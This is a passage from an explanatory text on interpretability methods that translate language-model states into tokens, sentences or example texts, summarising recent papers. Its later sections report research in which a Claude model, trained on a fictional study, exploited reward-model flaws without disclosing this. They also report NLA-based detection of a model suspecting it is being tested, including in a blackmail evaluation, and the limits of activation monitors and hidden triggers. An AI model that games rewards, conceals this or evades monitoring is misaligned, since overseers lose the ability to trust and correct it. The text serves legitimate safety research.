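is a list of scores, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. *Vocabulary projection* applies the same table to a state from an earlier layer, or to a unit's output weights. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the state or unit promotes, and those with the lowest scores are the ones it suppresses.

Each score is a dot product, so the state can contain any mixture of positive and negative numbers. Suppose "hot" has the column (1, −1), "cold" has (−1, 1) and "dog" has (1, 1). The state (2, −1) then gives these scores:

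| Part of the state | hot | cold | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number alone, (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Second number alone, (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Whole state, (2, −1) | 3 | −3 | 1 |

The first number raises the scores of "hot" and "dog" equally, and the negative number determines which one scores higher. The choice of axes makes no difference either. If we rotate the state and the columns of *U* together, the rotations cancel, as they did in the four-pixel autoencoder, and every score stays the same.

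The method still relies on a fixed set of directions, the columns of *U*, so it can express a state only as a list of tokens. The state in the Russian example might produce "Russian" and "Moscow", but the reader would have to guess that these tokens concerned the user.

Projection also works best in late layers, because *U* is designed for final states. The tuned lens, from the previous section, learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes to a state would affect the model's later computation, and averages the results over many positions in many texts. Shone and Dunlap used it to interpret units. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. Their J++ lens sorts states into clusters, calculates a separate average for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor results.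 In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

### Splitting a unit into word-like directions

Projecting a unit's weights onto the vocabulary can produce a list that mixes several topics. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that separates these topics using kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores. Units that earlier researchers had found to represent one concept had a median kurtosis higher than that of about 90% of random units in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

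ROTATE starts from a unit's weights *w* and searches for a rotated version *v* that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part favours directions that affect only a few tokens. The second keeps *v* close to the original weights.

For example, suppose a unit raises the scores of four tokens out of 100 by equal amounts. Two are words for cats, with nearly identical columns. The other two are legal terms, whose columns are also nearly identical but perpendicular to the cat columns. The kurtosis is about 23. Rotating the weights towards the cat words alone increases it to about 48, but reduces the cosine from 1 to 0.71. The rotation therefore lowers the total if λ is above about 0.4. ROTATE then hides the cat words and searches again, and should find the legal terms. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 such searches for each set of weights.

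To test the directions, the researchers took 100 random units from each of four layers. A language model described each direction, then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the unit significantly more than the others did. For comparison, the researchers tested the sparse autoencoder entries that best matched each unit's weights.

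| Layer | ROTATE directions that passed | Autoencoder entries that passed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

The comparison favours ROTATE because the autoencoders had learned to rebuild states, not to split up weights. Even so, more than half of ROTATE's directions in Gemma failed. The rotation seems to matter, because a simpler method that took the top tokens in batches did no better than chance in Gemma.

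ROTATE finds a unit's directions without running the model on any text, although the descriptions of those directions also drew on texts that activated the unit. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions for each unit, and in direct comparisons the result won two to three times as often as descriptions made by other methods. However, ROTATE favours directions that affect a few tokens, so it could easily miss a concept that no small group of tokens expresses.

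### Asking the model to describe a state

*Patching* can produce a sentence instead of a list of tokens:

1. Run the model on a text and record its state at one position.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for a description, with a placeholder for the thing to be described.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the placeholder's numbers with the recorded state.
4. Let the model continue writing.

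*Understanding AI from the Inside* covers one version of this, Patchscopes. The model multiplies the inserted state by its weights, as it would any other state, so positive and negative values need no special treatment and nobody has to choose which units or directions to describe.

However, the inserted state may be unlike the inputs the model was trained on, because a model normally receives the numbers for a word at the start of its computation, not a state from halfway through. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted such states into an untrained copy of a model, the copy wrote nonsense.

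Training can help a model put states into words. *Activation oracles* learn to answer questions about states from examples whose answers researchers already know. For instance, researchers might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its states during the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model is doing. But the oracle may have to generalise from a narrow set of examples, and the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. One oracle received a state from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks and invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

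### Translating the state there and back

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, doesn't need examples with known answers. It works like the autoencoders described earlier, except that a passage of English takes the place of the hidden layer. One copy of the language model, the *verbalizer*, turns a state *h* into text. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into a state *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of

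‖h − ĥ‖²

The gradient can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of each state, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The rebuilt states explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals after the training on summaries, and 60% to 80% after the full training. Because the researchers scaled every state to length 1, the descriptions can't show how strong a state was.

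The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the states should contain, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

### Does the description come from the state?

The main objection to these methods is that a fluent translator can write something plausible about almost any state, much as an image decoder can fill in missing details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the state doesn't contain. It certainly makes some things up, such as when it named a particular chronicle that a text about Korean historical records didn't mention.

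Rebuilding the state from the description is a partial safeguard, since a description unrelated to the state should give a poor reconstruction. But two networks trained together could develop a private code that carries information in the order or choice of words. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers tested the final version for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

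A good reconstruction doesn't show that every claim is true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the topic did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, because even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history. This may also explain why the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstructions improved. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions.

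Another test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned "rabbit" before the second line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and rebuilt a state from each version of the text. They added the difference between these two states to the model's own state. The couplet changed to match about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

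That result might show only that adding a "mouse" direction makes the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number but a separate instruction promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random direction did. The edit didn't supply the answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

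The objection is hardest to rule out when the verbalizer has already learned the answer. The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed flaws in the *reward models* that score a language model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model had then learned to exploit many of these flaws without disclosing this. Descriptions of its states sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it.

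But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its information about the study could have come from its own weights. A state that represented only a chocolate recipe might have been enough to prompt it to mention the study. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual preferences but not reward models, which counts against this explanation and suggests that the earlier states contained something more. A clearer test would be to start the verbalizer from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which had never been trained on information about the study.

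### Writing texts that anyone can test

A translator can also write examples instead of descriptions. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write texts that produce states pointing in a given direction, with a higher reward for a higher cosine between the state and the direction. This is close to activation maximisation, but with text instead of pixels. Anyone can check an example by running it through the original model and measuring the response.

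A version of Feng's model for Qwen3.6-27B matched new states better than either an NLA or a search through existing texts. Its advantage over the NLA is unsurprising, because Feng trained it to match states. It also activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder entries that Feng had kept out of its training. Feng's model and the NLA did about equally well at identifying the concept behind a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a state to change a model's behaviour.

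Running a text through the model confirms that the text activates the direction, but the reader still has to work out which part of it is responsible. The same is true of photographs that activate a unit in a vision network.

### How far can we rely on translators?

Despite their errors, translators can reveal what a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. This flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

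No one can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. When they made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every evaluation. The percentages mean little on their own, because flagging depends on how many positions the researchers sample. In an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA missed some suspicions that the model had written down.

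In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

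It is also impractical to have an NLA describe every state in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it generates about 500 tokens for each state. Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

### Putting vision features into words

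Researchers can also translate the states of vision networks into text. TEXTER, a method by Yamauchi and colleagues, starts from the synthetic image described earlier, which shows the six units or autoencoder entries behind a classifier's decision. It runs this image through the classifier and converts the resulting state into the format used by CLIP, which can compare images with text. The conversion is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it accepts any mix of positive and negative values. TEXTER then selects the closest descriptions from a list of 130.

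For one photograph of a cat, an earlier method that translated the whole state gave the explanation "cushions", while TEXTER gave "whisker spots". There were cushions in the photograph, but whisker spots are a more plausible reason for the label.

But the explanation sounds plausible partly because TEXTER chooses from a list of plausible descriptions. One language model wrote 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and another model wrote the other 30 after seeing the photograph and the class name. If the classifier had recognised the cat by a watermark that neither model mentioned, TEXTER would still have returned the closest description available. Erasing the whisker spots and running the classifier again would test the explanation more directly. Any fault in the synthetic image can also affect the words that TEXTER chooses.

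### What words lose and what pictures add

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) argues that images are better than words for representing what vision networks learn. The label "floppy ear", for instance, would hide the differences between InceptionV1's several floppy-ear units. People also recognise things they have no good name for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might even learn visual features that are unfamiliar to people and have no name.

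The argument is strongest for short labels. A longer description could give the length and droop of an ear, though readers would probably still picture it less accurately than from an image. The argument is much weaker for language models, where the Russian example shows that a sentence can express something an image can't.

Images also have a disadvantage in vision networks, because they need a value for every pixel. A picture of a floppy ear has to show some colour, even if the unit responds equally to ears of any colour, and a viewer can't tell from one picture whether the colour matters. A sentence can leave colour out or include the fact that it makes no difference. The two-choice test from the previous section could compare images and sentences for a given unit if one group of people saw the image, another read the sentence and a third got both.
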